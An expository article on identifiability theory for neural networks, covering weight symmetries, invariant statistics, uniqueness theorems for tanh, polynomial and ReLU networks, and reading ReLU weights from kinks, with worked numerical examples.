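# When a Neural Network's Behaviour Determines Its Weights

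## Functions, weights and the symmetries between them

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a score for each kind of animal, or a stretch of text into a score for each possible next word. The function depends on the network's weights, a list of adjustable numbers that can run into the billions. Training sets the weights through many small changes that bring the outputs closer to the data. Identifiability theory is the study of how much of that list one could work out from the function alone. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) trace the subject back to papers on smooth networks from the early 1990s. Much of the recent work, including theirs, concerns a simpler kind of unit, the ReLU.

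The theory bears on whether a model's weights hold evidence about its training that its behaviour does not. This matters to an investigator who has a finished model and wants to know how the developer initialized it, what data and optimizer they used, how many steps the training took, and whether the model was derived from someone else's. The investigator can run the model to study its behaviour or open the file to study its weights. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists audits and the detection of copied models among the reasons for comparing networks by something more robust than their raw weights, because someone who copies a model can change its weights without changing its behaviour.

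### A small network and its equivalents

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of neurons in one direction. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results along with a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The output layer computes the same kind of sum but applies no activation function. "Weights" usually includes the biases as well.

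Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, nine weights in all:

f(x₁, x₂) = 8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

At the input (1, 1), the sum inside each neuron is 2, so the network outputs 16 − 6 + 5 = 15. At (1, −1), the first neuron's sum is −2, so that neuron outputs zero. The second neuron's sum is 4, so the network outputs −12 + 5 = −7.

Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4, and divide its outgoing weight by 4:

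g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(4x₁ + 8x₂ − 4) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

At (1, 1) the first neuron now outputs 8 instead of 2, but its outgoing weight is 2, so the product is still 16 and the result is still 15. At (1, −1) its sum is −8, which still gives zero, so the result is still −7. The result is unchanged at every other input too, because ReLU(4t) = 4·ReLU(t) for every t. Any positive factor would work in place of 4, but a negative factor would make the neuron switch on where it used to be off.

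Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, is a second way to change the weights without changing the function, because it only reorders the terms of the sum. Both changes also leave the function unchanged in any hidden layer of a deeper network, as long as the next layer's weights change to match.

The realization map takes a setting of the weights to the function that the network computes. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings, within one architecture, that compute it. A symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged on every input. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that can be reached from it by a stated group of symmetries, here permutation and positive scaling. An orbit always lies inside a fibre, and identifiability theory is the study of when the two are equal.

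Orbits are large. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, point out that a single layer of 128 neurons has about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ orderings, and scaling adds a free positive factor for every hidden neuron on top of that. (The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, allow whole matrices to trade off against one another.)

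Deng and colleagues ruled out further symmetries of one kind in ReLU networks. They considered rules that transform every weight setting, always preserve the function, and are quasianalytic, a smoothness condition under which a rule's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. They proved that every such rule is a fixed reordering of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two neurons or channels in each hidden layer.

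That theorem covers only rules that work at every weight setting, and a particular setting can allow other changes that leave the function the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a single neuron, ReLU(ax + b). It outputs zero everywhere when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one pair of weights into the other. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that networks with additional symmetries make up a set of positive measure, so a random choice of weights has a positive probability of producing one.

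### Numbers that survive rescaling

Anyone who measures a property of the weights needs to know whether the symmetries can change it. They can change even the simplest one, the sum of the squared weights, which is 110 for f and 140 for g. Deng and colleagues recall a better-known example: rescaling can change the largest eigenvalue of the loss function's Hessian, a standard measure of how sharp a minimum training reached, without changing the function.

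Scaling does not change the product of the weights along a path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output. For the path from x₁ through the first neuron, the product is 1 × 8 in f and 4 × 2 in g, so the scaling factor cancels. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, built their theory on the full list of such products, including those for paths that start at a bias. They proved that this list and the sign of each weight together determine a network up to scaling, provided every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. Reordering the neurons also reorders the list, so it can change a single entry. The sum of the absolute values of the products over the four input-to-output paths is unchanged by both scaling and reordering.

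| Quantity | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 15 | 15 |
| Output at (1, −1) | −7 | −7 |
| Sum of squares of all nine weights | 110 | 140 |
| First neuron: squares of incoming weights and bias, minus square of outgoing weight | −58 | 92 |
| Sum of absolute path products | 33 | 33 |

The last row is an invariant statistic: a number computed from the weights that a stated group of symmetries does not change.

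The difference in the row above it shows that information is lost by keeping only invariant quantities. Deng and colleagues note that under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, this difference keeps its starting value for each neuron. If a developer trained that way and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the final weights would preserve a fact about the initialization that no test of the model's behaviour could recover. However, anyone with the file could overwrite it, since a suitable rescaling can give the difference any value.

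One can choose a canonical form, a single agreed representative of each orbit, and measure any quantity on it instead of looking for invariant numbers one at a time. Kutomanov requires that equivalent networks share the canonical form, that it be unique or nearly unique, and that a definite procedure produce it. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, first aligns the neurons with those of a reference network, then scales each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length one and adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate. For the first neuron of f or of g, the scaling step gives incoming weights of about 0.45 and 0.89, a bias of −0.45 and an outgoing weight of 17.9.

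Other choices are just as good. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) picks the member of each scaling class with the smallest weight norm. Under the usual squared norm, that would give the same neuron an incoming length and an outgoing weight of about 4.2 each. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) orders the neurons by their first weight. Kutomanov objects that such orderings are unstable. The objection seems fair, because when two neurons have nearly equal first weights, a tiny change swaps them, and every statistic that depends on position changes abruptly.

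### Three senses of "identifiable"

Weights are identifiable when their fibre is exactly one orbit, so that the function fixes them up to the stated symmetries. Stock and Gribonval found two conditions that together are sufficient for this in networks with one hidden layer. No two neurons may have proportional incoming weights and biases, and no group of neurons may have linear contributions that cancel. The network f meets both conditions. Its contributions are 8·(1, 2) = (8, 16) and −3·(2, −1) = (−6, 3), which do not cancel because their sum is (2, 19). Someone who knew f perfectly could therefore compute the 33 in the table without opening the file, but not the 110.

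This is the global sense of the word, in which the comparison runs over every weight setting of the architecture. Local identifiability is weaker and asks only about weight settings close to the given one. Stock and Gribonval show the difference with a function of one variable that falls to zero at x = 0, stays flat until x = 1 and then rises. Two networks compute it:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

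Both networks are locally identifiable, because no small change to their weights other than a rescaling preserves the function. They are not globally identifiable, because they compute the same function with different output biases. A proof of local identifiability alone therefore does not rule out a quite different network with the same behaviour.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, use a third notion, identifiability among generic weights. Weights have this property if every generic setting that computes the same function lies in the same orbit. A non-generic setting outside the orbit may still compute that function. According to them, an earlier theorem of Phuong and Lampert, for networks whose layers never widen, establishes identifiability only among generic weights. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden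 layers have width at least two has an open set of weights that are identifiable among all weights, not only generic ones.

An open set of weights can be a small part of the weight space, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues warn that the existence of some identifiable weights does not make generic weights identifiable. Deng and colleagues define a stronger property of an architecture. It concerns the weight settings at which small changes can alter the function in the most independent directions the architecture allows, and it requires uniqueness for almost every such setting, compared only with other settings of that kind. Networks with one hidden layer have this property, but it is not known which deeper networks do.

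### Generic weights and trained weights

"Generic" means outside an exceptional set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. Authors differ on which set they exclude. Grillo and Montúfar impose two conditions. First, the boundaries at which neurons switch on and off must cross one another without coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point in a plane. Second, the product of the weight matrices of successive layers must have the highest rank its dimensions allow, even after any selection of neurons is deleted. The flat-bottomed function above breaks the second condition because the two neurons' linear parts, −x and x, add up to exactly zero. If the first weight is changed from −1 to −1.01, they no longer cancel, and the alternative network no longer works.

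Exceptional weights may still turn up in practice, because a trained network's weights are not drawn at random. Gegenfurtner and colleagues observe that the quantities conserved by training restrict which weights it can reach from a given start. Weight decay pushes each neuron towards a balance between its incoming and outgoing weights, and exact balance is itself a condition of measure zero. Balance doesn't violate either of Grillo and Montúfar's conditions, since rescaling affects neither, but it does show that the argument from random draws no longer applies.

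Design choices matter more because they can place a network in a measure-zero subset of the fully connected networks of the same size. This happens when a network has no biases, has most of its connections set to zero, or shares weights as a convolution does. A theorem about generic weights in the larger space may not apply to such a network. Stock and Gribonval therefore define identifiability relative to a permitted set of weights, and the choice of set can determine whether the weights are identifiable. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the function x as ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t for any number t, so the weights are not identifiable. If the output bias is forbidden, t must be zero and the weights become identifiable.

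Copied neurons create a different kind of ambiguity. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, their combined contribution of 8·ReLU(t) could be 5·ReLU(t) + 3·ReLU(t) or any other split, and the function doesn't determine which. A random draw of weights would never produce exact duplicates, but a developer who widened a trained network by copying its neurons would produce them on purpose. An investigator would want to know about this part of the training history, but the resulting weights lie in the exceptional set.

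### What counts as behaviour

The theorems so far assume knowledge of the exact function on all real inputs, which no investigator ever has. This is the strongest meaning of "behaviour", and the only one that supports the full conclusion that behaviour fixes identifiable weights up to symmetry.

Often only the function's values on a restricted set of inputs matter, such as photographs or grammatical text, and fibres can then be larger. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is identifiable from the whole line but, as Stock and Gribonval show, not from any bounded part of it. Between −10 and 10, for instance, 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10 gives the same values. The two functions differ only beyond 10, so that at x = 12 the first gives 12 and the second 14. If a neuron stays off throughout the restricted set, its exact weights have no effect on the outputs there, so those outputs can't determine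 them.

Querying a model yields only finitely many numerical outputs, and different functions can share them. The two checks on f and g gave 15 and −7. The function 11x₂ + 4 gives the same outputs at those inputs, and two ReLU neurons can compute it, but at (0, 0) it gives 4 where f gives 2. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for changes of the weights that preserve the outputs on a given batch of data, whether or not they preserve them on other inputs. Finite data can still support a local conclusion. For f, a result of Stock and Gribonval guarantees that the outputs at some set of at most nine inputs rule out all nearby weights except rescalings. Which inputs work depends on the weights, and more distant weights may still give the same outputs.

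The weakest kind of behaviour is labels only, where a query returns the winning class and no numbers. If the label is the sign of f, doubling both outgoing weights and the output bias changes the outputs at the two test inputs to 30 and −14 but leaves the label at every input the same. The result is a different function, so no permutation or rescaling of hidden neurons leads back to f. Erdogan removes a freedom of this sort in classification networks by fixing the size of the last layer as a whole. Probabilities give more information than labels but less than scores. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, so Zhao and colleagues list the corresponding shift of the last layer's weights as a symmetry. Labels alone could determine the weights at most up to the usual symmetries and an overall scale on the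 output, and even that requires the labels at every input.

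## Uniqueness theorems for smooth activation functions

The first uniqueness theorems were about tanh, an activation function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Tanh networks have fewer symmetries than ReLU networks, and the theorems about them are more complete.

### One hidden layer of tanh units

Reordering the neurons preserves the function of a tanh network, just as it does with ReLU. Rescaling doesn't, because tanh(4t) is not 4·tanh(t). Tanh has a different symmetry, the sign flip. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), one can reverse the sign of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together:

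3·tanh(2x + 1) = −3·tanh(−2x − 1)

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so a network with one hidden layer of two neurons has 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent weight settings. A ReLU network has infinitely many.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only ambiguities in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, provided no neuron is removable. A neuron is removable in three situations:

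- Its outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights don't matter.
- Its incoming weights are all zero, so its output is a constant that the next bias can absorb.
- Its incoming weights and bias are equal to another neuron's, or exactly opposite, so the two can merge. For example, 2·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(−2x − 1) is just −3·tanh(2x + 1).

A network is irreducible if none of its neurons can be removed. Anyone with the weights can check this directly, without having to assume that they are generic. An investigator who already knows the exact function of an irreducible tanh network can learn only the order and signs of its neurons from the weights. Reordering neurons or flipping their signs, unlike rescaling them, doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the function determines that sum.

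The proof starts with two irreducible networks that have one input and compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of shifted and scaled tanh functions that equals a constant. Sussmann's lemma rules this out unless some of the functions are equal up to sign. Each neuron in the first network must therefore have a partner in the second whose incoming weight and bias are either both the same or both negated. Two neurons in one network can't share a partner because the networks are irreducible, so the neurons pair off. The outgoing weights in each pair must then agree up to the same sign.

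Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, explain the independence of these functions by extending them to complex inputs. Tanh is bounded on the real line but has poles, points where it goes to infinity, at ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. The poles of tanh(ωx + θ) lie on a vertical line with real part −θ/ω, at heights that are odd multiples of π/(2|ω|). For tanh(2x + 1), the line is at −0.5 and the poles nearest the real axis are at heights ±0.79. If several neurons have poles on the same line, the one with the largest |ω| has the poles nearest the real axis. Only another neuron on that line with the same |ω| could cancel them, and it would equal the first up to sign. Without such a neuron, the sum has a pole and can't be constant. For networks with several inputs, Vlačić and Bölcskei fix the inputs one at a time, at values that keep the network irreducible,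 until only one still varies.

The poles also determine the weights. A vertical line of poles at −0.5, with the lowest at heights ±0.79, gives an incoming weight of 2 and a bias of 1, up to a shared sign. The strength of the pole gives the ratio of the outgoing weight to the incoming one. Nobody can query a model at a complex input, but the exact values of such a function on any short interval of real inputs determine it everywhere, including its poles. Tanh networks therefore avoid the problem in the ReLU example |x|, where a bounded set of inputs did not determine the weights. The argument requires exact values on the whole interval.

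Other researchers extended the one-layer theory in the same years. According to Vlačić and Bölcskei, Albertini and Sontag's line of work settled the question for every activation function with an "independence property", meaning that its shifted and scaled copies satisfy only trivial linear relations. It also covered recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves. Kůrková and Kainen (1994) studied when two feedforward networks represent the same function. Grillo and Montúfar credit them with characterizing the classes of equivalent weights and drawing attention to redundancy.

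### Reading a deep network from its singularities

Fefferman's *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994) gave the first uniqueness theorem for networks with several hidden layers. The proof also uses complex inputs, for which each additional layer of tanh units produces a more intricate pattern of singularities.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has a pole at the point p. A second-layer neuron that receives its output applies tanh to a sum that behaves like β/(z − p) near p, for some number β. This sum equals a pole of tanh at infinitely many points near p, so the second-layer neuron has infinitely many poles that accumulate at p. In a third layer, poles accumulate at each of those poles in turn. The number of levels of accumulation therefore gives the number of layers. The spacing of the poles gives information about the weights, because in the coordinate 1/(z − p) the poles approach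 an evenly spaced row with gaps of π/|β|. Fefferman showed that the full pattern of poles determines the architecture, weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips.

His proof assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and that the outputs are the neurons of the last layer. The biases must be nonzero and different from each other within a layer. For any two neurons in the same layer, the ratio of their weights from the same neuron below must not equal any fraction whose denominator is at most 100D², where D is the number of neurons in the layer.

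Random real numbers satisfy the condition on ratios with probability one, but numbers stored in a computer may not. In the 16-bit half-precision format, every weight is, apart from its sign, a power of two multiplied by a whole number no larger than 2047. The ratio of two such weights, taken in the right order, is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most 2047. For a layer of five neurons, the condition excludes ratios with denominators up to 2500. So no half-precision network with a layer of five or more neurons satisfies Fefferman's conditions.

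Fefferman asked for minimal hypotheses that guarantee uniqueness, and Vlačić and Bölcskei found them for tanh networks. Their theorem covers any feedforward tanh network, including those with missing connections or connections that skip layers. It requires that every neuron lead to the output, and that no two neurons with the same inputs have weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Any two such networks that compute the same function are the same up to reordering and sign flips, even if they are not assumed to have the same architecture. The exact function of an irreducible tanh network therefore determines its number of layers and its wiring as well as its weights. The theorem does not give a procedure for finding the network.

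### Identities that generate the symmetries

Vlačić and Bölcskei derived this from a more general account of how symmetries arise. They start with identities in which a weighted sum of shifted and scaled copies of the activation function equals a constant. For tanh, the only nontrivial identity is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which gives the sign flip. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) satisfies σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so flipping a neuron's signs also requires changing the biases in the next layer.

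Some activation functions have identities that change the number of neurons. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½·ρ(2t) + ½·ρ(2t − 1)

At t = 0.6, for example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.1. One can use this identity to replace a neuron with two, then one of those with two more, and so on, so infinitely many networks compute the same function.

Vlačić and Bölcskei proved that such identities account for every pair of networks with the same function exactly when no irreducible network computes zero everywhere, apart from the trivial network with no neurons. The reasoning resembles that for linear equations, whose solutions are unique when only zero maps to zero. If two networks computed the same function and no sequence of identities connected them, one could use them to build a nontrivial irreducible network that computed zero. For tanh, the argument from poles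 shows that no such network exists.

Such networks exist for ReLU. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is zero for every x. The two neurons are in different layers and have different inputs, so no identity of the one-layer kind can remove them. The theory therefore shows that ReLU has further ambiguities but doesn't list them, and a full list would have to include identities that span several layers. Removing redundant neurons would not remove all the ambiguities, because Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of ReLU networks that no smaller network can replace, yet whose functions don't determine their weights.

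A smooth activation function does not guarantee that a network's behaviour determines its weights. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) point out that ReLU and its smooth relative GELU both satisfy σ(x) − σ(−x) = x. Two neurons with opposite input and output weights can therefore pass a signal through unchanged. For GELU, (σ(sx) − σ(−sx))/s also equals x for every nonzero s, so the pair's weights can be rescaled continuously without changing its output, which is not possible for a single GELU neuron. Fefferman's method relies on an activation function's poles at complex inputs, so it cannot be applied to GELU, which has none.

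Training can produce such pairs. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and during the second half of training rewarded them for treating a photograph and its mirror image consistently. If mirroring the input leaves a network's output unchanged, mirroring all its first-layer weights gives another set of weights that computes the same function. If the weights are also identifiable, the new set must be a reordering of the original, with sign flips if the activation is tanh. As predicted, the first-layer tanh neurons either came in mirrored pairs, some with reversed signs, or were themselves symmetric or antisymmetric. With GELU, many neurons in the network trained to reproduce its input instead had a negated copy, the arrangement that bypasses the activation. The researchers also fitted a linear map to predict the first-layer activations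 for a mirrored input from those for the original. In the networks that reproduced their input, the median relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU. The copies were only approximate, but they show that training can move a network towards weights that a random draw would almost never produce.

### Polynomial activations

With a polynomial activation, the network's function is a polynomial whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights, so identifiability becomes a question about systems of polynomial equations. Researchers also study this case because polynomials can approximate any continuous activation on a bounded set. However, uniqueness for the approximating polynomials does not guarantee uniqueness for the activation they approximate. For example, generic polynomials come arbitrarily close to σ(t) = t, but a network with that activation computes only the product of its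 weight matrices, which leaves the separate matrices largely undetermined.

The simplest polynomial activation is a power, tʳ. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any nonzero a multiplies its output by aʳ, so dividing its outgoing weights by aʳ leaves the network's function unchanged. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposed measuring an architecture's expressiveness by the dimension of the set of functions it can compute, and conjectured that this dimension reaches its expected value when r is large enough. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture and showed that reordering neurons and rescaling their weights are then the only ways to change generic weights without changing the function. It is enough for r to exceed 6m²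 − 6m + 1, where m is one less than twice the largest hidden width, provided no layer before the output has width one.

In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) lowered the required degree to 2d − 1 for a layer of width d in networks without biases. If the layers never widen, squaring is enough, but a network with a single output needs degree three in its last hidden layer. Their method reduces a deep network to its pairs of successive layers and treats each pair as the decomposition of a multidimensional array into simple terms. For deep networks, this gives a weaker conclusion, that generic weights have only finitely many alternatives apart from reorderings and rescalings. They conjecture that there are no such alternatives.

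For particular weights, two networks of the same shape can compute the same function even though no reordering or rescaling of neurons connects them. Usevich and colleagues give an example. The first network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the results, and squares again, so it outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The second network squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead. Its next layer combines these squares into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, then squares both. The first of these squares is one output, and subtracting the second from it gives the other, (x₁² − x₂²)². At the input (2, 1), for instance, both networks output 25 and 9. Each pair of successive layers, taken alone, is unique up to reordering and rescaling, but the function of the whole network does not determine which features the first layer computes.

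A generic polynomial contains several powers of t, and a rescaling of the weights that preserves the network's function for one power fails for another, so only reorderings of the neurons should remain. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) proved in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* that if the degree is large enough, only finitely many other weight settings give the same function as generic weights. For two hidden layers of width two, their proof requires a degree above 24⁸, or about 110 billion, though they expect this bound to be very loose.

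Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a result much closer to Sussmann's in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*. With one hidden layer of width d, no biases and a generic polynomial activation of degree at least 7d² that is zero at zero, the weights are unique up to reordering exactly when no neuron is inactive or duplicated. They proved the same for deep networks when the degrees grow fast enough from layer to layer. The general case depends on a conjecture that applying a generic polynomial of high degree to distinct polynomials gives linearly independent results, which would play the role of Sussmann's lemma. Some activations don't need the conjecture, such as (t + 1)ʳ − 1, for which degree 15 is enough if no hidden layer is wider than two.

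In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) report a recent proof by others that covers generic weights in deep networks without biases. Their own theorem is about residual networks, in which each block adds its input to its output. The table shows what these results require at width 128.

| Activation and network | Sufficient degree at width 128 | What the function leaves open for generic weights |
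|---|---|---|
| Power, deep (Finkel and colleagues) | above 388,621 | Reordering and rescaling |
| Power, deep (Usevich and colleagues) | 255, or 2–3 if layers never widen | Reordering, rescaling and finitely many alternatives |
| Generic polynomial, one hidden layer (Kohn and colleagues) | 114,688 | Reordering |
| Generic polynomial, deep (reported by Dahlgren and colleagues) | 162,692 | Reordering |
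| Generic polynomial, residual (Dahlgren and colleagues) | 5 | Nothing |

Most of these degrees are far too high for a usable network. The residual result stands out because its degree doesn't depend on width or depth, and because not even reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged. Each block in Dahlgren and colleagues' model computes σ(Wx + b) + x, so each neuron adds its output to a particular coordinate of x, and swapping two neurons would send their outputs to the wrong coordinates. The proof uses the fact that the activation multiplies the degree of its input, so the highest-degree terms of the output come from the last block. Matching these terms recovers that block's weights, and subtracting its contribution leaves the output of the block before it.

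Uniqueness is still only generic. If σ(0) = 0, a block with no biases and all-zero weights passes its input through unchanged, so swapping it with a neighbouring block does not affect the function. The model is also simpler than the residual blocks in a transformer, which usually have a second weight matrix after the activation. The neurons between the two matrices can be reordered as before, so the theorem does not rule out that symmetry in language models.

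## How the kinks of a ReLU network reveal its weights

ReLU networks have kinks, rather than poles, from which to read the weights. A ReLU network's function is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes only at kinks, where some neuron switches on or off. Kinks lie at real inputs, so someone who can query the model can find them.

### Straight kinks from the first layer

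Adding a third hidden neuron to the network f gives a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h(x₁, x₂) = 8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 2·ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 5

The first neuron switches on along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. At (1, −1), on one side of the line, only the second neuron is active, so the gradient of h (its slopes in x₁ and x₂) is −3·(2, −1) = (−6, 3). At (1, 1), on the other side, the first neuron is active too, and the gradient is (2, 19). The gradient changes by (8, 16) between these points, and by the same amount wherever one crosses this line.

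The line gives the first neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor, since 4x₁ + 8x₂ = 4 and −x₁ − 2x₂ = −1 describe the same line. A neuron's signature is its incoming weights up to an unknown nonzero factor. The size of the change in gradient, about 17.9, gives the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weights, 8 × √5. No query could separate these two numbers, because rescaling the neuron changes both but leaves their product and the network's output the same. In the canonical form that gives incoming weights length one, the neuron's outgoing weight is 17.9, so an investigator could find this entry without opening the file.

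Grillo and Montúfar give the jump a sign by measuring the change in gradient along the unit vector that points across the line. Crossing in the opposite direction reverses both the change and the vector, so the sign stays the same. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's jump is its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. The three jumps in h are about 17.9, −6.7 and 10. If several neurons switch along the same line, the function shows only the sum of their jumps, so it can't show how copied neurons divide their contribution.

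The lines and jumps don't show on which side of its line each neuron is active, because ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t has the same kink and the same jump as ReLU(t). For h, this leaves 2³ = 8 possibilities, whose functions differ by linear terms. We can tell them apart by the gradient at one point. At (1, 1), the three neurons contribute (8, 16), (−6, 3) and (6, −8) to the gradient if they are active there, and zero if they are not. The eight possible sums are all different, and only the sum of the first two contributions equals h's gradient there, (2, 19). This step fails if the contributions of some group of neurons sum to zero, as they do in the flat-bottomed function ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1).

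Only the output bias is left to find. At (1, 1), h is 15 and the active neurons contribute 16 − 6 = 10, so the output bias is 5.

### Functional dimension

The network h has 13 weights: six from inputs to hidden neurons, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and an output bias. For each hidden neuron, one direction of change only rescales its weights and leaves the network's output the same. Subtracting these three directions leaves ten, which matches the number of measurements. A line in the plane takes two numbers, an angle and a distance from the origin, so three lines take six. The jumps take three more, and the output bias takes one. The active sides add nothing to the count because they are discrete choices.

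The functional dimension is the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can alter the function. To compute it, one forms the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at a list of inputs with respect to every weight. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest rank this matrix can have, over all weight settings and all finite lists of inputs. Some weight settings only allow a lower rank. If the outgoing weight 8 in h were zero, small changes to the first neuron's incoming weights and bias would have no effect on the function, so the rank could be at most eight.

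Counting the path products of Stock and Gribonval also gives ten. In h there are six products for paths from an input, three for paths from a hidden bias, and the output bias. While no neuron switches, the output is a linear function of these products. At (1, 1), for example, the first neuron contributes 1·8·x₁ + 2·8·x₂ − 1·8. Stock and Gribonval prove a similar result for networks of any depth. At most inputs, small weight changes alter the output by a fixed linear function of the change in the path products. Whether nearby weights can give the same outputs is then largely a question of linear algebra. Their bound on the number of well-chosen inputs needed to settle it is twelve for h, compared with nine for f. At least ten are necessary, since each query returns one number and there are ten directions to determine.

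With more hidden layers, the path products are no longer independent. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 15 path products, but its functional dimension is 11, which is its 15 weights minus four rescalings.

### Bent kinks from deeper layers

Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, work through a network of exactly this shape. Its first layer computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂). Its second layer computes

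b₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂ − 1) and b₂ = ReLU(−a₁ + 2a₂ + 2)

and the output is q = b₁ + b₂.

The first-layer neurons switch along the axes, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. b₁ switches along the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 where x₂ is positive, and along the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, because a₂ is zero there. These two parts meet at (1, 0) and form the bent hyperplane of b₁, the set of inputs at which b₁ switches. Each input in this set is a critical point of b₁. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.) The bent hyperplane of b₂ runs along x₁ = 2 up to (2, 0) and then along x₁ − 2x₂ = 2.

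The angle of the bend gives a weight in the second layer. The direction perpendicular to b₁'s bent hyperplane is (1, 0) below the horizontal axis and (1, −1) above it. The direction changes because a₂ switches on above the axis, which adds (0, 1) times the weight from a₂ to b₁ onto (1, 0), so that weight must be −1. As with any signature, this value is relative to b₁'s other incoming weight, which is 1.

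The bend also shows which neuron is in the earlier layer. A later neuron has no effect on the sum inside an earlier one, so the earlier neuron's hyperplane passes straight through the crossing. According to a theorem in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, a bent hyperplane bends exactly where it crosses the hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer. The theorem excludes a set of networks of measure zero and assumes that the function has different slopes in neighbouring regions. Under these conditions, if two bent hyperplanes cross and neither bends there, their neurons are in the same layer.

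Depth also complicates the jumps. Take a network with m hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, …, Wₘ₊₁. Close to a given piece of a bent hyperplane, let Dⱼ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron of layer j and a 0 for every inactive one. If neuron i of layer k is the only neuron that switches at this piece, Grillo and Montúfar's formula for the jump is

c = ‖eᵢᵀ Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁‖ × Wₘ₊₁ Dₘ Wₘ ⋯ Dₖ₊₁ Wₖ₊₁ eᵢ

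where eᵢ is the vector that picks out neuron i. The first factor is the length of the gradient of the sum inside the neuron. The second is the neuron's effect on the output through the active neurons above it, with one entry for each output. To derive the formula, write the gradient on each side as a product of weight matrices with the inactive neurons removed. The two products differ only in the term that passes through neuron i, and the formula measures that term along the perpendicular direction.

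In q, it gives these jumps:

| Neuron | Where it switches | First factor | Second factor | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x₁ = 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a₂ | x₂ = 0, with x₁ < 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a₂ | x₂ = 0, with 1 < x₁ < 2 | 1 | −1 + 2 | 1 |
| a₂ | x₂ = 0, with x₁ > 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| b₁ | below the horizontal axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₁ | above the horizontal axis | √2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| b₂ | below the horizontal axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
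| b₂ | above the horizontal axis | √5 | 1 | 2.24 |

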